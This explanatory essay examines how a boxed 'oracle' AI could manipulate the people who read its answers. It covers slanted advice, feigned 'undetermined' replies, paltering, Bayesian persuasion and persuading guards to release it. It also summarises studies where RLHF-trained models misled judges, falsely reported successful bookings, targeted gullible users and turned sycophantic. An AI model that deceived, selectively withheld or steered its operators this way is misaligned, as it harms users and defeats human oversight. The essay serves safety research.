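# How a superintelligent oracle could manipulate its users through its answers

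## What an oracle AI is and why it looked safe

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only through its answers to questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or internet connection. It replies to typed questions with text, which has an effect only if a person reads it and acts on it. LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early debate about oracles, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

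The idea appeals to people who worry that a very capable machine could do great harm if it acted on its own, because the machine would only do the thinking and humans would do the acting. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded in *Thinking inside the box* that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but that it remains potentially dangerous. The main danger is that a superintelligent oracle could use its answers to manipulate the people who read them.

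Superintelligence here means a system much better than humans at reaching goals across almost all domains. The breadth matters because a system with one narrow skill, such as a pocket calculator, can beat everyone at that skill without having any model of its user. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) gave reasons for taking superintelligence seriously. Food and the size of the birth canal limited the evolution of the human brain, but neither limits a computer. Even a machine with only human-level ability would have large advantages. It could think a thousand times faster, research every relevant fact before replying, and exist in many copies with different skills that share knowledge far more readily than human colleagues do. Armstrong suggested picturing an oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together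 perfectly at high speed. He took no position on how likely any of this is, and assumed only that nobody has shown it to be impossible.

In this debate, the "box" is the physical and software confinement that leaves an oracle no channel except its answers. The "operators" are the people who run the oracle, question it and decide what to do with its answers. "Social engineering", a term from computer security, means getting what one wants from a guarded system by influencing the people who guard it instead of attacking the software. For example, a caller might pose as the IT department and persuade an employee to read out a password.

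### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with other kinds of AI, and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarises the distinctions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-term. Suppose a city wants shorter journeys to work. An oracle would answer questions about which junctions cause the delays. A genie told to cut delays by a fifth would re-time the traffic lights, redirect the buses and then wait for the next command. A sovereign would run the transport system for years and decide for itself when to dig a tunnel.

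The practical difference is that with an oracle, a human decision always comes between what the machine works out and what happens. Grace proposed sorting AI systems on two scales. Oversight is the degree to which people have a continuing say in what the system does. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts on a set of preferences, rather than reacting to stimuli or following rules whatever the consequences. Oracles rank high on oversight but could fall almost anywhere on goal-directedness, because an oracle might be a passive tool (Bostrom counts calculators as narrow oracles) or a rational agent whose only available act is to answer. The worry about manipulation mainly concerns the rational agent.

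Bostrom thought each of these kinds of system could do more or less what the others do. If an oracle can write out the design of a machine or the full text of a computer program, and someone is willing to build or run it, then asking the oracle a question can have the same effect as giving a command. So an oracle's appeal has to rest on people finding it easier to control, not on its being weak.

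Bostrom judged a genie more dangerous than an oracle because a genie needs access to the world to carry out commands. An owner who plans to confine a genie heavily would do better to deny it that access and ask it for blueprints instead. Bostrom did not treat the ranking as obvious, though. An oracle that answers one person's questions makes everyone's safety depend on that person, and an oracle that works as its builders intended can still be used maliciously.

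### What the 2012 paper assumed

Armstrong dates the manuscript of *Thinking inside the box* to 2011. The journal *Minds and Machines* peer-reviewed the paper, accepted it on 24 May 2012 and published it that June, a decade before the public had useful chatbots. The paper was not about any particular technology. Armstrong explained in the companion paper that it is very hard to predict which approach would produce a general AI, so he looked for problems that many designs would share.

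Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a setup that favours the oracle's operators. The oracle runs in one physical location, such as a particular computer, and the operators can easily shut it down and reset it. Its background knowledge sits in a read-only store, which they can attach or detach as needed.

Each assumption makes the oracle easier to contain. Operators can physically isolate a machine that is all in one place. A reset erases whatever the system had worked out about its questioners. A detachable, read-only store lets operators decide what the system knows about, say, human psychology, and the system cannot use it to leave notes for a later version of itself. These assumptions strengthen the paper's argument because, if an oracle is dangerous under such favourable conditions, there is no reason to expect it to be safer under worse ones.

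Large language models, the technology behind the chatbots of 2026, fit this picture only in part. Resetting is the closest match, since a provider can start every conversation from the same weights (the model's stored numbers) with no trace of the last one. Location is a poor match, because providers run many copies of a model at once. The detachable store is the worst match, because much of a language model's knowledge is stored in the same weights as its skills, and nobody can simply remove the knowledge and keep the skills.

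The paper also did not assume that a more intelligent machine would be kinder. It relied on the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that, in principle, a system could have almost any final goal however intelligent it is. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve whatever goal a system has, whether curing a disease or counting the grains of sand on a beach. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Both claims concern what is possible, not how likely a given oracle is to have bad motives. They still remove one popular reason for trusting it.

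### Why oracles attracted the authors

If intelligence does not by itself produce good motives, the builders of a superintelligence must either give it good motives or find a way to make it safe without them. Oracles looked promising because they seemed to allow the second option, and because people already know a great deal about how to confine things.

Armstrong's companion paper describes physical barriers that a determined builder could use to contain an oracle. The computer could sit inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in a chamber filled with inert gas or held at vacuum. It would have no manipulators and little or no control over anything with moving parts. High explosives could surround the cage, with a gatekeeper willing to detonate them, and a concrete bunker could enclose everything. Engineers understand what these measures do, but no one could say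 the same of most ideas for controlling an AI. Armstrong preferred crude barriers to clever ones because an oracle might conceivably hack a very advanced electronic lock through a blinking light, but could not break down a wall without limbs.

The ban on moving parts exists because a superintelligence with access to a manufacturing base would have too many ways to escape for its guards to foresee them all. A well-built box removes all of these and, in Armstrong's assessment, leaves only social engineering. This makes the oracle safer, but the stronger the box, the more safety depends on the people who read the answers.

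Oracles also had a political attraction, which Armstrong illustrated with groups that hold incompatible values, among them libertarians, communists, religious movements, environmentalists and neo-Nazis. Any group that built an autonomous AI it considered safe would have to give it most of the group's own values, and the group's opponents would then see that AI as a menace. But all these groups would agree that a safe oracle is an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. Armstrong wrote that "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant" to the safety of an oracle, while it matters enormously to the safety of an AI that acts.

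He inferred from this that a safe oracle is also much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. He compared the two using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A full account of what a political or religious movement values would be very long, and the specification of a safe oracle can leave all of it out. By this measure, a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder, though Armstrong added that nobody needs to take the calculation too literally.

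A short specification can still be very hard to meet. Before a machine can be made to "stay in the box", someone has to define what that means. The definition would have to allow harmless waste heat to leave the box but forbid a laser that blasts the surroundings, even though both are energy crossing the same wall. Armstrong conceded that the friendliness problem, which is the problem of giving an AI goals that provably keep it from harming humanity, is "not much simpler" for an oracle. Anyone who solved it for an oracle could most likely solve it for an autonomous AI too, and would then not need the oracle.

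The argument from agreement is more useful politically than technically. It gives rivals a reason to back the same kind of project, but it doesn't tell them how to build an oracle or stop them from fighting over who gets to ask the questions. The description of an oracle they would all accept also doesn't rule out manipulation, since the system could choose an accurate answer for its effect on the reader.

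Armstrong thought it too extreme to argue that, because a superintelligence could perhaps talk its way out of any box, effort should go into preventing general AI altogether. He thought it unlikely that anyone could persuade the world to give up AI research or accept the draconian checks that a reliable ban would need, and he held that imperfect precautions are still useful. Operators can also add safeguards to the box by restricting what the oracle may say, checking its answers or shaping its goals. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection, arguing that nobody could build an oracle that only answers questions and has no goals.

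The 2012 paper therefore examines only whether confinement can make an AI safe if it would be unsafe when free. It deliberately assumes the worst about the AI's motives, because an AI with reliably good motives would hardly need a box. But the confinement can never be complete. An oracle that cannot send out answers is useless, so its builders must leave open a channel to the people who receive them.

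### Oracles and the AI of December 2026

Few of the people who use AI today use a boxed system. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and now offers agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). By early December, it was opening Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users around the world (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Systems that use tools and carry out tasks are closer to genies than to oracles. People still ask them for advice, and the evidence on whether that advice changes what people do is mixed. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet gave to charity no differently after talking to an AI, a person or nobody. Advice about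 people's own lives seems to have more effect. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's model GPT-4o, 75% reported that they had followed its advice.

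## Why a system that only answers questions might try to influence its readers

A well-built box leaves an oracle no way to affect the world except through the people who read its answers. The argument that it might try to influence those people has four premises:

1. The system has a real-world preference, meaning a preference about how the world goes, beyond giving an accurate answer.
2. It can predict how its readers will react to different answers.
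3. Readers act on its answers.
4. Some answer open to it serves its preference better than the plain truth does.

The "plain truth" here is the answer an expert with no stake in the matter would give. If all four premises hold, the system has a reason to give a different answer, chosen for its effect on the reader. Often this will be manipulation, which is influencing people toward the influencer's ends by methods they would reject if they understood them.

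Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle how to shorten hospital waiting times, and suppose the oracle's training happens to have left it with a preference for more computing power. The plain truth is that hiring nurses would work best. The oracle predicts a 10% chance that ministers who hear this will build a large computing centre to manage appointments instead. It predicts a 40% chance if its answer dwells on how past hiring drives went over budget. The value of an answer *a* to the system is

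V(*a*) = Σ P(*r* | *a*) × U(*r*)

where the sum runs over the readers' possible reactions *r*, P(*r* | *a*) is the probability of a reaction given the answer, and U(*r*) measures how well the result of that reaction fits the system's preference. If a new centre counts as 1 and no centre as 0, the plain truth is worth 0.1 and the slanted answer 0.4. The calculation involves no malice, and no wish to leave the box.

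This argument assumes that the system chooses its answers based on their consequences. A system could prefer certain outcomes and still follow an overriding rule to answer plainly, much as a judge can apply a law she dislikes. So the premises show that an oracle would have a reason to manipulate its users, but not that it would do so.

### Removing the premises one at a time

Without a real-world preference, U is the same for every reaction, so the calculation gives the oracle no reason to choose one answer over another. Its mistakes could still mislead people, but not consistently toward any particular outcome. Observers can therefore recognise an aim from the outside. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the signature of intention as reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. An oracle's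 operators should suspect a preference if its errors about hospitals, harbours and schools all led to new computing centres, but would have much less reason to if the errors led to unrelated outcomes.

An oracle that prefers some outcome can deliberately steer readers toward it only if it can predict how they will react to its answers. A superintelligence is probably capable enough to predict this. A much weaker system may influence readers without predicting their reactions, because training by trial and error reinforces whatever ways of answering worked on people in the past.

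If readers never acted on the answers, the oracle could do nothing through them, but it would also be useless. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. Operators therefore have to let people act on some answers, and can only limit which ones and when.

The premise that another answer would serve the system better than the plain truth is false if the system happens to prefer the truth, or if there is only one answer to give. An oracle asked for the four-hundredth digit of pi has very little choice in what to say. But an open question that calls for a page-long reply has thousands of acceptable answers, and it would be a coincidence if the plainest one also served the system best.

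An oracle with a strong preference about the world might answer honestly for years, because a long record of good advice makes people more likely to follow its later advice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the general version of this problem, the "treacherous turn", in which a system with harmful goals behaves well until it can achieve them. An honest record is therefore weak evidence that an oracle has no preferences about the world.

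### Gaining power and steering from inside the box

The most familiar example of a manipulative oracle is one that persuades someone to let it out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes how an oracle might guess each person's weaknesses and find the arguments that would convince them to grant it power or liberty. To succeed, the oracle needs someone to take a specific action, such as connecting a cable or handing over a password. Operators can forbid such actions in advance and can usually tell afterwards if someone has taken one.

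An oracle can also get what it prefers without leaving its confinement. In the hospital example, it needs only a building. The same paper warns that even a severe limit on the length of answers would not stop an oracle from using their content to push human development in a particular direction. A rule against releasing the oracle doesn't help, because the operators break no rule when they follow the advice they built it to give. Nobody could notice at any point that something had gone wrong, since each decision looks like an ordinary choice made on good information.

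Some cases fall between these two outcomes. The oracle might supply a brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. Or it might become so important to the economy that people no longer dare to switch it off, whatever it does. The operators would then have lost the control that made confining it seem safe, even though nobody had granted it anything.

Whether the system steers its readers or seeks power first depends on what it prefers. If people would willingly satisfy the preference without noticing it, as with the computing centre, steering is enough. If they would refuse once they recognised it, the system has more reason to seek power first. The difference matters for testing, because an operator who would never release the oracle may still follow its advice on hospitals.

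### Where a preference could come from

Nobody would deliberately build an oracle that wants computing centres, but developers could give one a preference about the world by accident, most simply by setting its goal wrongly. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues illustrated the problem with an apocryphal nail factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, and huge, useless ones when it was set by weight. A similar mistake with an oracle might be to reward its medical advice whenever patients later report less pain. Good treatment would reduce complaints of pain, but so would advice that made patients feel foolish for complaining. This error would give the oracle a preference for fewer complaints, which discouraging advice may satisfy more easily than the truth.

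Training a system to pursue a rough measure of what we want becomes riskier as the system gets more capable. Improving the measure at first improves what it stands for, but past some point it no longer does, and a more capable system is better at reaching that point. A correctly written goal doesn't guarantee safety either, because a system can learn a different goal that fits every training example but departs from the intended one in new situations. This is called "goal misgeneralisation". Language models can also pick up unintended goals from their training text, most of which was written by people with goals of their own. A model that learns to continue their writing may also learn to pursue their goals, including self-preservation.

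The exact mistake may matter less than it seems, because a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, knows more and controls more of its surroundings. So even a mistaken goal about pain reports could give a capable oracle a reason to care whether its operators switch it off.

Even a goal of accuracy can give an oracle a reason to influence its readers, if the goal covers future answers as well as the current one. Consider an oracle whose goal is to make its answers as accurate as possible over the coming years. More computing power would let it examine more possibilities before it replies, which would make its future answers more accurate. Its operators read its answers and decide how much hardware to buy. A slightly worse answer today could therefore increase total accuracy if it led them to buy a larger machine. The oracle would then prefer more hardware because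 of its accuracy goal, even though no one gave it that preference.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that a system with a long-term accuracy goal might improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. For example, traffic is easier to forecast in a city where everyone drives the same route every day, and an oracle that advises on traffic has some influence over which routes people take.

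Both problems disappear if the oracle's only goal is to answer the current question well, with no credit for anything that happens later. But it is hard to ensure that training produces this narrow goal and not the broad one, because an oracle with either goal would give the same answers in any test where the two don't conflict.

### What models learn from human approval

The most direct route to influence is through a training method that AI companies already use, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. The score reflects how readers react, so being true raises an answer's score only if readers can recognise that it is true. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing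 LLMs for User Feedback* that maximising a reward gives a system an incentive to influence whoever supplies the reward, by any means that works.

This route requires neither a grand plan nor superintelligence, so researchers can test it on ordinary models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did so with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, models answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for their choice. In the other, they wrote computer programs. The researchers trained small models of about seven billion parameters with standard methods, without instructing them to deceive anyone. They then used 250 questions to compare each model before and after training.

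The judges were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to assess each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly. They did not know which version of the model had produced each answer.

| Task and training signal | Rise in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
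|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The judges approved the models' answers more often after training, although the answers were barely more correct. In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time after training. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passages, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. In the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the tests a judge was likely to try but failed others.

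Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance. This suggests that a detector's success on deception that was trained in deliberately is weak evidence that it will catch deception that arises from ordinary training.

The judges had only three minutes to check an argument about a long text, and would surely have caught more with an afternoon. But the operators of a superintelligent oracle would be in a similar position on any question they couldn't work out themselves, however long they had.

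The models in this experiment knew nothing about the individual judges. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a model can tell its readers apart. They trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and, in most settings, behaved almost entirely well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

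In one setting the model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Users rated it poorly when it reported the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it advised people who were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead tended to enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

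The result most relevant to oracles came from a therapy-like setting. The researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that these users would reward the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence. Their background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and encourage their harmful behavior, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this without being told explicitly that a user was gullible.

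The safeguards tested gave mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to replace its lie about the booking with a subtler tactic, asking whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather. A user might eventually discover a false booking but probably wouldn't think to check a remark about the weather.

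These users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training does with exploitable feedback, but does not measure how much real feedback is exploitable. Williams and colleagues called the smoking scenario unrealistic. The models also did not plan far ahead. They influenced ratings within one or two turns, and when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not grow much. The study does weaken the idea that only a brilliant psychologist could manipulate people, because an eight-billion-parameter model learned which users to target through random variation and reward. An oracle with a handful of regular operators would have far more data on each of them to learn from.

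A milder version of the same thing happened to real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that was fully released on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began fully withdrawing the update the next day. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

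The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the company changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. It is better evidence of how sycophancy can go undetected, because OpenAI's checks relied partly on users' approval, which sycophancy can raise. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

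These models behaved as if they preferred a particular reaction from the reader, though none tried to gain power and it is debatable whether any had a preference in the full sense. For an oracle that learns from its operators' ratings, behaving as if it had such a preference is enough to make some answers more rewarding than the truth.

### The objection that an oracle needs no goals

The main objection to this argument is that an answering system doesn't have to prefer some outcomes to others. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in a 2012 critique posted on LessWrong. He distinguished an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out, from a tool, which only displays it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to the driver. The driver can ignore the route or ask for one without tolls, and the program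 has no preference about which road the driver takes. Karnofsky suggested that very advanced AI could work in the same way.

The comparison is most convincing for questions with a simple measure of success. Journey time is easy to define, and a driver soon finds out if the route was bad. A request for a plan to end a civil war has no such measure. The system would have to search through many possible plans and rank them by its own standard, and the user could not easily tell whether that standard was good. A system can rank plans without aiming to have one carried out, so Karnofsky's distinction still holds. But the builders of a tool have to show that training produced only the ranking and not that aim as well.

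The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have gone furthest in trying to design such a system, which they call Scientist AI. In 2025 they described agency as resting on intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning, whereas a program that learns to label photographs as accurately as it can has no preference among labels unless its builders make it count one label double. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three properties to be dangerous, so they keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

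Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories that could explain a body of data and gives each a weight. The weight is proportional to the theory's prior probability, which is higher for simpler theories, multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory were true. An "inference machine" then answers questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, it reports

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, *T*) × P(*T* | data)

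where the sum runs over the theories *T*. Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a new drug equally well, and one implies that the drug is certainly harmful while the other implies that it is certainly safe. The machine would report a 50% chance of harm, where an ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and sound sure of it. No computer could add up every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum.

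The design also distinguishes what people say from what is true. A chatbot learns from the sentence "this drug is safe" that people write such things. Scientist AI would record that a particular person wrote it and treat the drug's safety as one possible cause of the statement, alongside others such as the writer's employer. It could then estimate whether the drug is safe without imitating anyone's opinion or wish to persuade.

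The design aims to remove two of the four premises, though readers would still act on the system's answers. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, so nothing in training gives it a preference about those effects. Each question also has exactly one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects, although self-fulfilling predictions complicate this because more than one answer can turn out to be right. The system also keeps no memory between questions.

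Earlier work on oracles, the 2012 paper included, asked how to contain a superintelligence that already had goals. Bengio and colleagues turned this around in their 2026 paper, which proposes training the system inside the box so that preferences are very unlikely to form at all. The paper calls such a predictor "disinterested" and proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

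probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor drawn at random from the distribution that training starts with has some chance of being dangerous, and that chance can depend on how well the predictor does by the training measure. R is the highest such chance at any level of performance. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that chance. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

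The paper argues that R should be tiny because serious harm requires coordinated errors. The system would have to underestimate danger across many questions in ways that fit together, and very few of the possible patterns of error do this. C should be small because training does not take consequences into account, so it does not favor the predictors that cause them.

### Replies to the objection

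One reply is that a network trained to predict well might develop an internal process that pursues its own goal, even though nobody rewards it for doing so. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that this is unlikely because a theory with a hidden agenda is longer than the same theory without one, and each extra bit of length halves its prior probability. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten. Scheming would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. They added that this threat needs more research.

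The theorem doesn't refute the reply either, because it doesn't establish how large C is. It seems plausible that the machinery for long-range planning also helps a network predict what people will do, since people plan. If so, training would favour networks with that machinery because they predict better, even though the consequences of their predictions play no part in training. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental links of this kind and argue that they are probably weak. The theorem holds only if they are right, and finding out requires experiments on real networks.

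The paper describes other gaps. It lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished algorithm for meeting them. It also acknowledges that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which questioning would not reveal. Its guarantee covers only dangers that require many coordinated errors, not a single honest mistake with terrible results. Still, the argument gives a definite reason to expect a system trained this way to be safer than one trained on approval. Scientist AI's training would not directly reward answers that succeed in influencing people, as the experiments with judges and simulated users did.

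Another reply is that users could easily turn the tool into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues describe for Scientist AI. A user writes a short program that queries the predictor about what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the reply, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The user's goal and the program's record give the whole system preferences and memory, even though the predictor still has neither. Bengio and colleagues note that users could do this unintentionally, and that competition between companies and between countries already rewards more autonomous systems.

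The safety of a goalless oracle therefore depends partly on what its owners connect to it. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, since a tool that people misuse is still a tool. An assembled agent that needed someone's cooperation could ask the predictor which message would most likely secure it, and an honest predictor would answer accurately. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and withhold any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too high. They also call for legislation and international treaties, because whoever builds the loop could leave that check out.

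## How true, selective and withheld answers can change a decision

An oracle that prefers a particular real-world outcome may be able to promote it without saying anything false. This influence is hard to detect because the obvious way to check an answer is to verify each statement in it, and a misleading selection of true statements would pass.

### Choosing which truths to report

Operators cannot solve the problem by demanding the whole truth. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that an informative answer has to simplify, since nobody could take in everything a superintelligence knows about a hard question. Operators who want useful answers therefore have to permit some distortion. Suppose a city asks whether to cross its river by bridge or by tunnel, and 40 facts bear on the choice, but a one-page answer has room for only five. The oracle can pick those five in 658,008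 ways, some of which favour the bridge and others the tunnel. The council can verify all five facts and still not know whether the other 35 would have changed its mind.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) defines paltering as actively using true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying, which requires a false statement, and from omission, where the deceiver keeps quiet. An oracle that preferred the tunnel might report that wind closed a similar bridge on 30 days last year, knowing that the new site is sheltered.

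The order of the facts matters too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built a system that arranges true fragments so that a reader infers something the fragments don't establish. In one case, posts about the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. The reader concluded that he was the first victim, though the posts didn't establish this. When the researchers tested 1,090 rumours on 14 language models, 12 of the models accepted them more than 65% of the time. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt.

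Those readers were language models, so the rates are weak evidence about human operators. The team also tested the models in invented worlds, where the researchers knew which claims the evidence supported. The models' beliefs moved in similar ways whether the support was valid or not. This result may apply to people better than the rates do. If people respond the same way, operators can't recognise a misleading answer by how strongly it affects them.

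A rule against false statements gives people some protection. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue for the theory. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points. Around nine in ten of the theories were false, so the model was still mostly moving people away from the truth. Selective truth may not explain all of the 4.6-point rise, because automated fact-checking rated 5.9% of the model's main claims as false even under the rule. But a superintelligence would presumably be much better than GPT-4o at finding true statements that mislead.

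Emphasis alone can shift opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages carried an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Attitudes moved toward the summary people saw by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

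People may not notice this kind of influence. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 278 people on AI summaries of product reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews to the summaries, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. So asking operators whether an answer influenced them is a poor safeguard.

### Declining to answer

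An oracle can also influence its users by withholding answers. As the 2012 paper noted, it could redirect research by replying "undetermined" to questions of its choosing.

Suppose a research council can afford one programme to develop a better battery. It could pay for laboratory tests of new materials or for a large computer simulation. The oracle is allowed to reply "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and like the health ministry's oracle it prefers more computing power. It knows that the laboratory programme would succeed in three years and the simulation in nine. The council asks whether each would succeed within ten years. The oracle replies "undetermined" about the laboratory and "yes" about the simulation. The council sensibly chooses the simulation and buys the computers.

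The "yes" is true, but the "undetermined" is false because the oracle does know the answer. The council has no way to check what the oracle knows. Even if another country's laboratory produces the battery three years later, that doesn't show that the oracle could have predicted it. The council wouldn't learn much from counting refusals either. An oracle that can't answer a quarter of its questions could guess at some of them and withhold the same number of answers it does know, leaving the total unchanged.

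Forbidding "undetermined" would make things worse, because an oracle that really didn't know would have to guess. The council could instead ignore the reply and keep the view it held before it asked. That helps, but the council would still have a confident "yes" for one programme and no answer for the other.

Withholding information is sometimes in the reader's interest. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender and an attacker both read an AI's advice. There are four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation guarantees a win for the defender in two of them and for the attacker in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, the defender wins half the time, no better than without advice. If it reveals the situation only when that helps the defender, the defender wins three-quarters of the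 time. A general ban on selective answers would rule out this kind of help.

### Steering a committee that knows the adviser's rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selective advice can work even on a perfectly rational reader who knows exactly what the adviser is doing and why. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The same numbers would also work for a committee that decides whether projects go ahead.

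The committee approves a project only if it thinks the project is at least 50% likely to be safe. Before any advice, it thinks each project has a 30% chance of being safe. The adviser wants every project approved. It designs a test, tells the committee how the test works and truthfully reports the result. Every safe project passes, and each unsafe project passes with probability 3/7. A report of "safe" means only that the project passed this test.

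The committee uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out what the report is worth:

P(safe | "safe") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The report leaves the committee at exactly 50%, so it approves. The bottom of the fraction is the overall chance of a "safe" report, which is 60%. The other 40% of projects fail the test, and the committee rejects them because only unsafe projects fail. In a typical batch of 100 projects, 30 safe and 70 unsafe, the results are:

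| Advice | Safe projects approved | Unsafe projects approved | Total approved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The adviser's test | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Without advice, the committee wrongly rejects 30 safe projects, and with the adviser's test it wrongly approves 30 unsafe ones. Its 50% threshold implies that it considers the two errors equally bad, so the advice leaves it no better off. The adviser gets 60 approvals instead of none.

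The adviser gets the most approvals by reporting 3/7 of unsafe projects as "safe". If it passed any more of them, a "safe" report would leave the committee less than 50% confident that the project was safe, and the committee would reject everything. Passing fewer would only reduce the number of approvals.

The adviser cannot make the committee more optimistic on average. The committee's estimate ends at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, so it still averages the 30% it started at. Any rational reader's average estimate stays the same in this way, whatever the test. But the adviser can choose how the estimates are spread around that average. It raises the estimate just to the threshold in as many cases as possible and lets it fall to zero in the rest. The adviser loses nothing when the estimate falls to zero, because the committee would have rejected those projects anyway.

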